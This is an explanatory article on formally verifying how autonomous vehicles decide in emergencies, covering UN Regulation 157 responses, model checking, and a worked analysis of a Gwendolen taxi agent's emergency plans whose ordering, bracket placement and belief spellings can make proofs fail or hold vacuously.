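# Formal verification of how autonomous vehicles decide in emergencies

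## Decisions, emergencies and what a proof can say about them

An autonomous vehicle drives with little or no human control. Its software takes in sensor data, chooses what the vehicle should do next, and operates the steering and brakes. The part that makes the choice, called the decision logic, selects between braking, swerving, pulling over, handing control to a human and carrying on. Formal verification is a family of mathematical methods for proving that software meets a precisely stated requirement in every situation the analysis covers. If the software does not meet the requirement, many of these methods give an example of a situation in which it fails.

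Engineers turn to such methods because driving alone is a poor way to find rare mistakes. Test drives are still the de facto standard of evidence, according to *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, a paper by König, Heinzemann and colleagues from Bosch, the Volkswagen software company Cariad and the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler. The paper cites statistical work suggesting that confidence from test drives alone might take "ludicrous amounts of driving". The problem is worse for emergencies, because a test fleet meets few of them and a wrong choice in one can kill someone.

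### Where the decision sits

Driving software usually follows a sequence of sensing, planning and acting, which König and colleagues divide further. Cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) supply measurements, and the sensing software combines them into one picture of the lanes, the other road users, their speeds and where they will probably go. Planning has three steps. A strategic planner picks the route, a behaviour planner picks the manoeuvre, such as following the lane or changing it, and a trajectory planner works out the exact path as a series of accelerations and curvatures. The actuators turn those into movement of the brakes, motor and wheels.

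The decision logic is the behaviour planner. Suppose a lorry sheds part of its load on a motorway, and the sensing software reports a stationary object in the lane 80 metres ahead. The decision logic of the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose decisions are under study) chooses between braking in the lane and moving left, and the trajectory planner computes the curve. The decision logic works from statements such as "object in this lane, 80 metres, not moving", rather than from camera pixels. These statements are its beliefs, which it currently treats as true but which may be false.

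This layer suits exhaustive analysis better than the others because its options are few and distinct, whereas a steering angle varies continuously. König and colleagues isolated the behaviour planner from the rest of the software to analyse it. Their planner is ordinary C++ code, but in some research systems the decision logic is an agent program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans.

The layers are harder to separate in an emergency, because some emergency braking may happen below the layer that chooses manoeuvres. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, separates the layers by timescale. Tactical functions, such as lane choice and overtaking, work over seconds. Operational functions work over milliseconds, and the regulation's examples include "braking to avoid an emerging hazard".

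### Three responses to an emergency

The same European Commission regulation defines emergency operation as operation in response to events that require prompt action to limit harm to people or property. These events may arise on the road, such as another car cutting in or heavy rain obscuring a camera's view, or from a failure in the vehicle itself.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the clearest text on the possible responses, and it distinguishes three. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or unseparated oncoming traffic, with a driver in the seat who may be doing something else.

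An emergency manoeuvre is hard braking or evasive steering to avoid or soften an imminent collision. The regulation defines a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² (a loss of 18 km/h every second) would not avoid it. The system then brakes as hard as necessary, up to full braking capacity, and may also swerve. It may cross a lane marking only if that is at least as safe for everyone as braking, and the swerve must not cause a collision with somebody else. When the risk has passed, the system continues driving.

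In a handover, or "transition demand", the system prompts the driver to take control because it has detected a failure or cannot handle conditions ahead, such as missing lane markings. It keeps driving in the meantime. The warning must escalate within four seconds.

A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a stable, stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, when the trip cannot safely continue. The system begins the manoeuvre if the driver has not responded to a handover demand, at the earliest ten seconds after the demand started, but a severe failure allows it to begin immediately. The vehicle heads for the least risky stopping place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane, and aims to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². Afterwards the system switches off, and the car does not move again without a human.

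A handover is too slow a response to a car that cuts in and brakes. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and stopping from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. One event can also require several responses in turn. The regulation lists a load falling from a truck among the events that require a handover, but if the load lands close in front, the car must brake fully first. The decision logic must choose the right responses and put them in the right order.

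Under the European Commission rules, a vehicle that needs no driver has only two options left while it is moving: the emergency manoeuvre and the minimal risk manoeuvre. A vehicle with both a manual and a fully automated mode may switch between them only at a standstill. An operator, on board or working remotely, may request a minimal risk manoeuvre but may not drive.

These rules are changing. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One of the legal instruments, a draft UN Regulation on automated driving systems, is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave the contracting parties six months to object, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. GlobalAutoRegs' online catalogue of vehicle rules also lists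 a proposal, *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026), to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a phrase about fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", though the new phrase keeps the idea of a planned retreat to a safer state.

### States, transitions and exhaustive search

To prove anything about decision logic, engineers first describe it as a system that moves from state to state. A state assigns a value to every variable in the description, such as the ego vehicle's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the manoeuvre in progress. A transition is a permitted step from one state to the next. Many states have several successors, because the description must allow for things the decision logic does not control, such as what the car ahead will do. The environment model is the part of the description that specifies what roads, sensors and other road users may do.

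König and colleagues write such a system as S = ⟨X, I, T⟩, where X is the set of variables, I is a formula true of the permitted starting states, and T is a formula true of a pair of states exactly when the system can step from the first to the second. A run, or path, is a sequence of states that starts in a state satisfying I and follows T at every step. A state is reachable if it occurs on some run.

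A property is a requirement written as a logical formula. The simplest useful kind is an invariant, which must hold in every reachable state. An example is "the ego vehicle is not touching another vehicle". Other properties concern the order of events and are written with the operators of temporal logic. "Always P" is true of a run if P holds in every state along it. "Eventually P" is true if P holds now or in some later state. Combining them gives properties such as "always, if a severe failure occurs, then eventually the vehicle is at a standstill", which means that no severe failure leaves the vehicle driving forever. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a vehicle that stops after an hour satisfies the property. Engineers who want a stop within ten seconds have to write that limit into the formula.

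Model checking automatically explores every reachable state to determine whether a property holds. In the simplest version, the program begins with the starting states and repeatedly adds all their successors until no new state turns up. If it finds a violation, it prints the run that led there, which is called a counterexample. Real decision logic has far too many states to list one by one, sometimes infinitely many, so modern model checkers use formulas that describe large sets of states at once. nuXmv, the tool that König and colleagues used, does this. It can also limit its search to runs up to a certain length, but in that mode it can only refute a property, because finding no violation within 50 steps doesn't rule out one at step 51.

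Testing runs the actual software or vehicle in a selection of situations. Simulation does the same in an artificial world, which is cheaper, and safer when a failure could hurt someone. Both can reveal faults, but neither can show that none remain unless the selection includes every case. Model checking does cover every case, but only in a description of the system. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers cannot formally verify many complex systems themselves, so they either rely on testing instead or verify a model that preserves the system's relevant characteristics.

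### A controller that waits for a second reading

A small controller illustrates this. At regular intervals, it receives a sensor reading of either "clear" or "obstacle". Sensors sometimes report obstacles that aren't there, and braking hard for one is itself dangerous, so the designer makes the controller brake only after two successive "obstacle" readings. The controller therefore has to store the previous reading, which gives it four states, one for each combination of previous and current readings.

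| State | Previous reading | Current reading | Brakes | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | clear | clear | off | A, B |
| B | clear | obstacle | off | C, D |
| C | obstacle | obstacle | on | C, D |
| D | obstacle | clear | off | A, B |

The system starts in A. Every state has two successors because the next reading may be either value, and the environment model includes nothing else.

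The requirement that an obstacle is always followed at once by braking can be written as an invariant, which says that in every state where the current reading is "obstacle", the brakes are on. The model checker starts in state A, where the reading is "clear" and the requirement holds because there is no obstacle. It then moves to state B, where the reading is "obstacle" and the brakes are off, so the property is false. The counterexample is the two-state sequence A, B, in which the road is clear, then an obstacle appears and the car does not brake.

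The controller does what its designer intended, but that behaviour violates the requirement. A natural repair is to drop "at once" and require only that braking always eventually follows an obstacle. The controller fails this weaker requirement too. If the readings alternate forever between clear and obstacle, starting with clear, the system passes from A to B and then alternates between D and B. It never reaches C, the only state in which the brakes are on. A camera that detects a pedestrian in every other frame would produce this run.

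A weaker property does hold: the brakes are on whenever the previous and current readings both report an obstacle. Only C meets this condition, and in C the brakes are on. Checking the four states is enough to prove the property for runs of any length. Testing every possible sequence of 20 further readings would take 2²⁰ runs, a little over a million, and would still not guarantee that the property holds after the 21st.

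An engineer can also get a positive result by leaving the controller alone and changing the environment model. Suppose the model assumes that an obstacle, once it appears, stays in view for at least one more reading. The step from B to D then disappears from the table, and a stronger property holds: whenever a reading shows an obstacle, the brakes are on by the next reading. This result is useful only if the real sensor behaves that way. Even then, at 30 m/s and ten readings a second, the car travels three metres while the controller waits for its second reading.

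### From a verified decision to a safe vehicle

After a successful check, an engineer can report that the decision logic is verified: every run of the model satisfies the property. A passenger, or an approval authority, wants to know something else, namely whether the vehicle acts safely. An argument that gets from one to the other needs at least these premises:

1. The logic that the engineers checked is the logic that drives the car.
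2. The property captures safe behaviour.
3. The environment model covers what really happens.
4. The vehicle can carry out the manoeuvre in time.
5. The beliefs are true.

Therefore the vehicle acts safely.

Premise 1 is needed because the proof is about a description of the car's software. The table above has four rows, while the software has many thousands of lines, so a person or program must derive the description from the software without losing anything that matters. The premise also assumes that no other component, such as a separate emergency braking system, overrides the decision.

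Premise 2 concerns the formula. Leahy and colleagues observe that people expect a human decision-maker to act reasonably, but that it is very hard to write down as requirements what humans find obviously reasonable. Numerical targets do not remove the difficulty. Their example is a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Measuring that directly would mean running unverified vehicles for a very long time, so engineers must first translate the target into requirements on what the vehicle does, and that translation may be wrong.

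Premise 3 is about the runs that the model leaves out. Whether the toy controller passed a test of prompt braking depended on a single assumption about how long obstacles stay in view. A model of a motorway contains many such assumptions, such as how hard other drivers brake and how abruptly they change lanes. Leahy and colleagues add that nobody can model unknown aspects of an environment.

The last two premises concern perception and execution, the steps before and after the decision logic. Leahy and colleagues illustrate how these layers depend on one another with the rule that a vehicle seeing a pedestrian should stop at least ten feet away. To follow this rule, the system must perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop, and execute the stop. A proof about the decision does not automatically extend to perception or execution. König and colleagues state the corresponding assumptions openly.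 In their environment model, the planner has perfect knowledge of its surroundings and its commands are carried out without any imprecision.

In the toy controller, premise 4 is needed to get from the table entry "brakes on" to a car that has stopped short of the obstacle. The table contains no speeds or distances, so the proof is the same for a dry road and an icy one. Premise 5 is needed to get from an actual obstacle to a reading of "obstacle". If the sensor misses a concrete block in the lane, every reading is "clear" and the system stays in state A. The car then drives into the block with the brakes off, even though the verified property holds throughout the run.

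## Verifying an agent program with emergency plans

Premise 1, that the logic the engineers checked is the logic that drives the car, usually depends on a translation of the code into a model. Computer scientists at the University of Liverpool and the Federal University of Technology in Paraná, Brazil, tried to avoid this translation. They wrote a simulated taxi's decision logic, including its emergency plans, as an agent program and used a model checker that executes the program itself.

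### Beliefs, goals and plans

Most languages for agent programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes desires as the agent's long-term goals and intentions as the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms come from psychology but name ordinary data structures. An agent "believes" `harsh_environment` if that entry is in its list of beliefs, and stops believing it when the program deletes the entry.

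The taxi's programmers used a BDI language called Gwendolen. A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard and a body, as in this small example from Alves, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*:

`+!emergency_plan { B unexpected_emergency } <- stop;`

The trigger, `+!emergency_plan`, occurs when the agent takes on the goal `emergency_plan`. The guard, in braces, is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body lists what the agent should do, here the single action `stop`. A guard may also contain `~B` followed by a belief, which holds when the agent does not have that belief. `~B human_controller_ready` therefore holds both when the driver is known to be asleep and when the agent has no information about the driver.

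Dennis (2017) describes how such a program runs in *Gwendolen Semantics*. The agent repeats a cycle of six stages: it selects an intention to work on, collects the plans whose trigger and guard fit, applies one of them, carries out the next item in the plan's body, takes in new perceptions, and processes messages. The plans form an ordered list, and by default the agent applies the first one that fits. Because the agent carries out one item per cycle, a body with two actions takes at least two cycles. A new perception also becomes a belief only in a later cycle.

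Gwendolen has two types of goal. A "perform" goal makes the agent run a plan once. An "achieve" goal lasts until the agent holds a belief with the same name as the goal. If the agent finishes a plan and still lacks that belief, it looks for a plan again, using the beliefs it has by then.

### Executing the program instead of a model of it

Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF) is the checker for Gwendolen programs. It extends Java Pathfinder, a model checker for Java programs. An ordinary Java virtual machine runs a program along one path, but Java Pathfinder's modified machine records the points where execution could have gone differently and returns to each one to try the alternatives. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so it can run inside this machine with the agent program loaded. AJPF then checks whether the agent's beliefs, goals and actions satisfy a given property on every path.

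A hand-made model can differ from the code in ways nobody notices. For example, a modeller might treat the plans as an unordered collection from which the agent picks any that fits, as the theory of many BDI languages allows. That model would contain runs that a Gwendolen agent can never produce, and it would miss the effect of the order in which the programmer wrote the plans. AJPF uses the plans' actual order, but Dennis and colleagues describe this kind of checking as typically much slower than standard model checking.

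The agent still needs something to perceive, so Dennis and colleagues work out from the program which perceptions could reach it, supply them at random, and have the checker explore every combination. They do this without modelling the physical world. They aim to show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes is unsafe. This replaces the requirement "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens".

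One of their examples is a rescue robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. For every square, the checker tries both the case where the robot sees the person and the case where it doesn't. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. To prove that the robot really finds the person, they had to assume that the sensors are accurate, the motors work, and the person does not move. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person might keep missing each other. A major strength of the method is that it states these assumptions as separate formulas, which a reader can dispute, instead of hiding them in the code of a simulated world.

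Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, stress that AJPF checks the code that the agent will run in operation, and does so offline, so the check does not affect the running agent's performance. This supports premise 1 better than checking a translated model would, but it does not settle the premise, because the check covers only the agent program, its interpreter and a stand-in environment written in Java. In a vehicle, other software would replace that environment and turn distances and speeds into entries such as `avoidable_obstacle`, and the check would not catch mistakes in that software. Dennis also notes that an application may override the rule for choosing among plans, and that one variant of Gwendolen updates beliefs directly when a perception arrives instead of waiting for a later cycle. If a team installs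 a different configuration from the one it verified, the verification does not cover the installed program.

### A taxi with obstacles on three sides

In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) applied these tools to a taxi that carries passengers around a square grid. The taxi moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. It learns and remembers what the neighbouring cells contain. The obstacles never move, and hitting one does low, moderate or high damage to the taxi.

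Unavoidable collisions in this environment are partly a matter of definition. When obstacles fill three of the cells around the taxi, the environment treats the remaining direction as temporarily obstructed, leaving no safe move. Chance then determines whether the next move ends in a collision and how damaging each obstacle is. The taxi should head for the obstacle that does the least damage. This rule counts only damage to the vehicle and does not address the separate ethical question of whether a car should choose what to hit at all.

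Fernandes and colleagues checked that, when a collision is unavoidable, the agent chooses a direction with low damage if there is one, and otherwise a direction with moderate damage if there is one. They checked this on a single map. The taxi starts at (2,1) with obstacles at (1,1), (2,2) and (2,0), and its one ride is from (4,1) to (4,0). AJPF explored 25,465 states to a maximum depth of 444, on a 2015 laptop with 8 GB of memory. They write that they also verified all the agent's other plans, but the paper presents only this check.

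According to Fernandes and colleagues, the tools can verify every outcome of the damage classification. Three obstacles with three damage levels each give 27 combinations. In 19 of them at least one obstacle does low damage, and in seven more the lowest damage is moderate. The property covers those 26 and requires nothing in the last, where all three obstacles do high damage. The probabilities don't affect this kind of check, because even an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance gets its own branch. The checker finds the branches itself, so nobody has to list them or make sure none is missing, though someone could also test 27 combinations by hand.

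These results cover only one arrangement of obstacles. Even on a five-by-five grid, the smallest that fits the coordinates, there are 36 ways to block an interior cell on exactly three sides, and the map contains one of them. The taxi also starts the run already trapped. On a longer trip it would have collected beliefs about obstacles and failed routes, which its navigation plans use, so this run does not test whether those beliefs ever interfere with the choice of obstacle. The result would carry over to other maps if the guards on the plans for choosing an obstacle depend on damage levels and not on coordinates or history, but showing this requires examining the guards, because checking the 25,465 states does not establish it.

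Checking larger maps one after another soon takes a lot of computation. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by some of the same researchers on an inspection rover. They could not verify the planner's requirements by model checking on grids larger than four by four, so they turned to a proof-based method that covers grids of any size. But they had to verify an abstracted version of the planner instead of the original model, which gave up part of premise 1 and may have sacrificed some accuracy.

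### Red, orange and yellow emergencies

Alves and colleagues added three levels of emergency to the grid taxi. Yellow is an avoidable obstacle, which the taxi can drive around. Orange is a harsh environment, such as an icy patch of road. Red is an "unavoidable" obstacle, which in their road scenario means that the vehicle cannot find a safe path around it, perhaps because of oncoming traffic. The car may still be able to avoid a collision by stopping in time.

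In red and orange emergencies, the agent gives control back to the human if it believes the human is ready. If the human is not ready, the agent sounds an alarm and brakes or slows down. The chapter bases the handover on British guidance for trials, under which a test operator remains responsible for the vehicle, and on a wish to avoid programming a choice among several dangerous options. Verifying that the program meets this requirement does not show that the handover itself is safe.

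The chapter prints five plans, all triggered by the achieve goal `liability_controller`, which the agent has from the start. The table keeps their original order and spelling.

| Plan | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `B unavoidable_obstacles, ~B human_controller_ready` | sound alarm, brake |
| 2 | `B unavoidable_obstacles, B human_controller_ready` | take on the goal of resuming manual control |
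| 3 | `B harsh_environment, B human-controller-ready` | take on the goal of resuming manual control |
| 4 | `B harsh_environment, ~B human-controller-ready` | sound alarm, slow down, take on the goal of autonomous control |
| 5 | `B avoidable_obstacle` | take on the goal of autonomous control |

Alves and colleagues then state four properties, each in English and as a formula. In the formulas, □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and B, G and A mark the agent's beliefs, goals and actions.

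- Red: if the agent believes there is an unavoidable obstacle and does not believe the human is ready, it brakes. □(B unavoidable_obstacle ∧ ¬B human_controller_ready) ⇒ A brakes
- Red/orange: if it believes the human is ready and believes there is an unavoidable obstacle or a harsh environment, it eventually releases control. □(B human_controller_ready ∧ (B unavoidable_obstacle ∨ B harsh_environment)) ⇒ ◇G resume_manual_control
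- Orange: if it believes the environment is harsh and does not believe the human is ready, it slows down. □(¬B human_controller_ready ∧ B harsh_environment) ⇒ A slow_speed
- Yellow: if it believes there is an avoidable obstacle, it keeps autonomous control at some time. □B avoidable_obstacle ⇒ ◇G autonomous_control

The chapter gives no state counts or other output from AJPF for these properties. The discussion below therefore examines the printed plans and formulas, which may differ from the files the checker received.

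### Why the order of the plans matters

For now, we take the English wording of each property as its meaning and treat different spellings of a belief as one belief. Three emergency beliefs and the human's readiness can then occur in 16 combinations. The next table gives the first applicable plan for each combination and notes where that plan does not satisfy the orange or yellow property.

| Emergency beliefs held | Human not believed ready | Human believed ready |
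|---|---|---|
| none | no plan applies | no plan applies |
| yellow | plan 5: keep control | plan 5: keep control |
| orange | plan 4: alarm, slow down, keep control | plan 3: hand over |
| orange, yellow | plan 4: alarm, slow down, keep control | plan 3: hand over (yellow unmet) |
| red | plan 1: alarm, brake | plan 2: hand over |
| red, yellow | plan 1: alarm, brake (yellow unmet) | plan 2: hand over (yellow unmet) |
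| red, orange | plan 1: alarm, brake (orange unmet) | plan 2: hand over |
| red, orange, yellow | plan 1: alarm, brake (orange and yellow unmet) | plan 2: hand over (yellow unmet) |

In half of the combinations, more than one plan fits, and the agent's choice depends only on the order of the plans in the program. Alves and colleagues note, for example, that when the agent faces both an unavoidable obstacle and a harsh environment, it selects the plan for the obstacle because that plan comes earlier.

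The order of the plans is sensible. If the same five plans were reversed, an agent that believed in both an avoidable and an unavoidable obstacle would apply plan 5 and keep driving. It would brake in only one of the four combinations in which the red property requires braking. No single plan would contain a mistake, so reviewing the plans one at a time would not reveal the fault. A check of the real code can find this kind of fault, but a model with unordered plans would misrepresent it.

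With the printed order, the red and the red/orange properties hold in every combination they cover. The orange property fails in two of its four combinations because the agent brakes and never performs the action `slow_speed`. Braking also slows the car, but it doesn't satisfy the formula, which requires that specific action. The yellow property fails in five of its eight combinations because the agent either stops or hands over control when the property requires it to keep control.

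Whether the failures persist also depends on how Gwendolen treats goals. `liability_controller` is an achieve goal, so it counts as achieved only once the agent has a belief of that name. None of the five plans adds that belief, though the code that the chapter leaves out for resuming manual or keeping autonomous control might. In the program as printed, the agent loops endlessly, finishing a plan, finding the belief still missing and choosing again. When no plan fits, it keeps trying until one does. This is useful in a taxi, which should keep watching for emergencies after handling one.

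Because of the loop, some runs still satisfy the yellow property. Suppose the agent believes there is both an avoidable and an unavoidable obstacle, and brakes. If it then stops believing in the unavoidable one, it next chooses plan 5 and takes on the goal of autonomous control. This satisfies the property, which requires the goal only "eventually". But a property has to hold on every run, and if both beliefs persist, the agent keeps applying plan 1 and never reaches plan 5. The orange property fails for the same reason when the red and orange beliefs persist together, even in a version that requires slowing down only eventually.

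The two properties can therefore hold only if the environment model rules out these combinations or makes them end in time, or if a part of the program outside the printed fragment adopts the missing goal or performs the missing action. The chapter gives each grid cell a single status, so one cell cannot be yellow and red at once, but neighbouring cells can have different statuses, and the beliefs carry no coordinates. In the chapter's illustration, a taxi at (2,2) is next to both an avoidable obstacle at (2,3) and a harsh environment at (1,2). If the taxi perceives both cells and believes the human is ready, it hands over control and the yellow property is unmet.

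The simplest repair is to change the properties by adding "and no more serious emergency" to the orange and yellow conditions. The properties would then match the priorities that the programmer expressed through the order of the plans.

### What "always" applies to

The printed formulas differ in meaning from the English sentences beside them. In the red formula, the bracket closes before the arrow, and by the usual convention □ applies only to what directly follows it. The formula therefore means that if, in every state of the run, the agent believes there is an unavoidable obstacle and does not believe the human is ready, then the agent brakes. To match the English sentence, the whole implication must be inside the bracket, as in □((B unavoidable_obstacle ∧ ¬B human_controller_ready) ⇒ A brakes).

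A taxi might drive along a clear road for a minute, then meet an unavoidable obstacle while its driver is asleep, and do nothing. This run violates the English requirement but satisfies the printed formula. The formula's condition must hold in every state, and here it is false because the agent did not believe there was an obstacle during the first minute. In logic, an implication with a false condition counts as true.

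This is a case of vacuous truth, where a property holds only because the situation it covers never arises in the model. The printed fragment of the program lists an initial goal but no initial beliefs. If the full program also starts without any emergency belief, no run can meet the condition of any of the four formulas, so all four hold whatever the plans contain. The checker would report success even if plan 1 contained `drive` instead of `brakes`. Mixed emergencies would not make the orange and yellow formulas fail either, since no emergency would ever arise in the model.

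Moving the bracket does not fully fix the formula. As Dennis and colleagues define AJPF's logic, "A brakes" is true when braking was the last action to change the environment. When the agent has just come to believe there is an obstacle, it has not yet braked, so the corrected formula fails in that state, just as the toy controller failed the requirement to brake "at once". Plan 1 also sounds the alarm before it brakes. Because the agent repeatedly selects this plan during a lasting red emergency, it alternates between sounding the alarm and braking, and "A brakes" keeps switching between true and false.

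The requirement therefore needs an "eventually" in front of the action: □((B unavoidable_obstacle ∧ ¬B human_controller_ready) ⇒ ◇A brakes). The printed plans satisfy this version as long as the obstacle belief lasts until the agent next chooses a plan. If perceptions can change at random, the belief may vanish before then and the agent may never brake, in which case AJPF would return a counterexample. The engineers would then have to decide whether such a brief belief should lead to braking.

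Brackets are easy to misplace. The 2013 paper by Dennis and colleagues prints one property of the rescue robot with the brackets in two different places. The property is that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. The short formula applies "always" only to the condition, which is right in this case. The expanded version, which lists all nine squares, applies it to the whole implication. This is a much stronger requirement, and a robot that found the person in the second square and stopped searching would violate it.

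### Two spellings of one belief

The first two plans test for `unavoidable_obstacles`, but the properties and the chapter's formal list of the agent's beliefs use the singular, `unavoidable_obstacle`. Gwendolen treats the two names as unrelated beliefs, so the consequences depend on which one the environment supplies. The mismatch looks like a trivial slip, possibly the typesetter's.

Suppose the brackets are right. If the environment supplies the singular, the agent acquires the belief mentioned in the red property, but neither plan 1 nor plan 2 fits, so it does not brake. AJPF would find a counterexample, and somebody would correct the spelling. If the environment supplies the plural, the plans work as intended and the taxi brakes. However, the property is then vacuously true, because it is about a belief that the agent never holds. It would remain true even if the programmer deleted the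 braking action, so a proof of it would be worthless.

The name of the belief about the human is also inconsistent. It has underscores in plans 1 and 2 and in the properties, but hyphens in plans 3 and 4. Because a missing belief satisfies `~B`, this mismatch can make the wrong plan apply. If the environment supplies the version with underscores, plan 3 never applies and plan 4 applies in every orange emergency, so the taxi slows down and keeps control even when an alert driver is waiting to take over. If the environment supplies the version with hyphens, plan 1 applies in every red emergency, whether or not the human is ready, and the red/orange property meant to guarantee the handover is vacuously true.

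Even when engineers verify the exact program that drives the taxi, a proof can be vacuous because the property is about a situation that never occurs in that program. To check for this, they can ask AJPF to prove that the agent never believes there is an unavoidable obstacle while the human is not ready. This proof should fail, and a counterexample confirms that the situation arises in the model. They can also remove `brakes` from plan 1 and run the original check again. If the red property still holds, its proof does not depend on braking.

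### Agent programs in recent work

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, moved from emergencies to three traffic rules for road junctions. They verified 12 properties with AJPF. Because a Gwendolen plan contains no measure of time, they verified another 18 with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) cites research on vehicle platoons that also used AJPF to check decisions and Uppaal to check timing.

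The closest recent use of AJPF is for robots in general, not road vehicles. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses a BDI agent as the safety function of an autonomous robot and checks that agent against formal safety requirements with AJPF. A separate safety agent can be much smaller than the software that does the robot's main work, which suits a slow, exhaustive checker. But premise 1 then becomes a claim about the program that monitors the robot, and the argument must also show that this program can overrule everything else.

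The taxi's program treats each belief as either present or absent and doesn't model actions that fail. Other researchers have studied what it leaves out. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) covers agents whose beliefs are uncertain because of sensor noise, whose actions may fail, and whose choice of the next plan is left open. *Quantitative Operational Monitoring* (Farrell, Ferrando and Xu, 2025) combines probabilistic verification with data from the running system to assess each decision of a BDI agent as it happens.

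A vehicle contains many components besides its decision logic, and Luckcuck and colleagues, who include Dennis and Fisher, propose to connect them through contracts. Each contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees. Engineers first reduce the robot's network of components to a manageable model by hand, dropping some and merging others. They verify each component by whatever method suits it, such as testing for a learned vision system and formal proof for a planner, and then derive properties of the whole robot from the contracts. These properties therefore depend on a hand-made model, even if each component passes a check of its real code. As a safeguard, the accompanying tool turns the contracts into monitors that detect violations while the robot is running.

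## Which properties describe a safe manoeuvre

A careful engineer can fix misplaced brackets and misspelt beliefs. Even then, premise 2, that the property captures safe behaviour, can fail, because a formula may express exactly what its author meant and still allow a crash. Engineers either decide for themselves what a good response looks like or translate a regulation into formulas, and both methods leave gaps in emergencies.

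### Five patterns

Most requirements on a manoeuvre follow one of five patterns, in which □ again means "always" and ◇ "eventually".

| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never do X | □¬X | never swerve across a lane marking without knowing what is behind |
| Respond eventually | □(P ⇒ ◇Q) | after a severe failure, stop at some point |
| Respond within t seconds | □(P ⇒ ◇≤t Q) | after an obstacle appears, brake within one second |
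| Keep a fallback available | ∀□ ∃◇S | wherever the trip leads, a safe stop remains possible |
| Obey a rule unless an exception applies | □(¬E ⇒ R) | stay in the lane except when evading a collision |

The formula ◇≤t Q means that Q holds at some moment within the next t seconds. The symbols ∀ and ∃ refer to the runs that could follow from a given state, so ∀□ means "in every state of every run" and ∃◇ means "eventually, on at least one run".

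A property such as "never hit an obstacle" is not enough to describe a safe manoeuvre, because a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies every "never" property about driving. A car that brakes fully for every drifting plastic bag may also never hit anything in front of it, but the driver behind may well hit the car. Engineers therefore have to pair such a property with one that limits the car's response, for example "never brake harder than 5 m/s² unless a collision is imminent".

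A property of the form "eventually brakes", like the grid taxi's repaired braking property, is inadequate for emergencies because it sets no deadline. Checking it exposes decision logic that never brakes but misses logic that brakes too late. Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a concrete block comes into view 30 metres ahead. The car reaches the block in 2.2 seconds. If it hits the block and the decision logic commands braking a second later, the run still satisfies the property. No crash can refute the property, because braking might always come later. A model checker can refute it only with a run that goes on forever without braking, like the one the toy controller's alternating readings produced.

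A deadline fixes this if it depends on the car's speed and distance from the block. At a full braking rate of 8 m/s², which is plausible on a dry road, the car needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h. Braking must therefore start within 1.3 seconds if the block is 30 metres away, and within 0.6 seconds if it is 20 metres away. A formula with one fixed t would be too lax for some distances and needlessly strict for others.

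Engineers could specify the outcome, □¬collision (the vehicle never collides), instead of the vehicle's response, but the proof would then depend on tyres, brakes and other drivers as well as on the choice of manoeuvre.

### Keeping a way out

The fallback pattern differs because it concerns what the vehicle could still do, whether or not it ever does it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that violates it. An automated car reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who starts guiding it through. Halfway along, the radio connection degrades and the operator can no longer control the car properly. The automated system cannot carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre either, because the roadworks lie outside the conditions it was designed for. The car might hit a construction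 worker, or brake with full force in front of the vehicle behind.

In this scenario, an invariant about collisions would hold until the connection fails. The car violates the fallback property earlier, when it enters the roadworks with no way of stopping safely on its own. Brettin and colleagues propose permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition, using a system built solely for that purpose. Their safety argument then no longer depends on a reliable radio link, which they consider almost impossible to guarantee.

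The formula ∀□ ∃◇S requires only that, from every reachable state, some run leads to a safe stop. That run may depend on a lorry in the next lane slowing down to make room, and if the lorry driver does not cooperate, the vehicle cannot follow it. A stronger version requires that the ego vehicle can choose its moves so as to reach a safe stop whatever other road users do. Logicians treat this as a game between the vehicle and its environment, in which the vehicle needs a winning strategy. However, if the environment model lets other road users do anything at all, no such strategy exists on a busy road.

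### Regulation 157 as formulas

One advantage of basing a formula on a regulation is that other people have already debated the numbers. The current series of amendments to United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, took effect in January 2023. Judging by the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the first four supplements did not change its time and deceleration limits. A proposal of July 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), deals with approval procedure.

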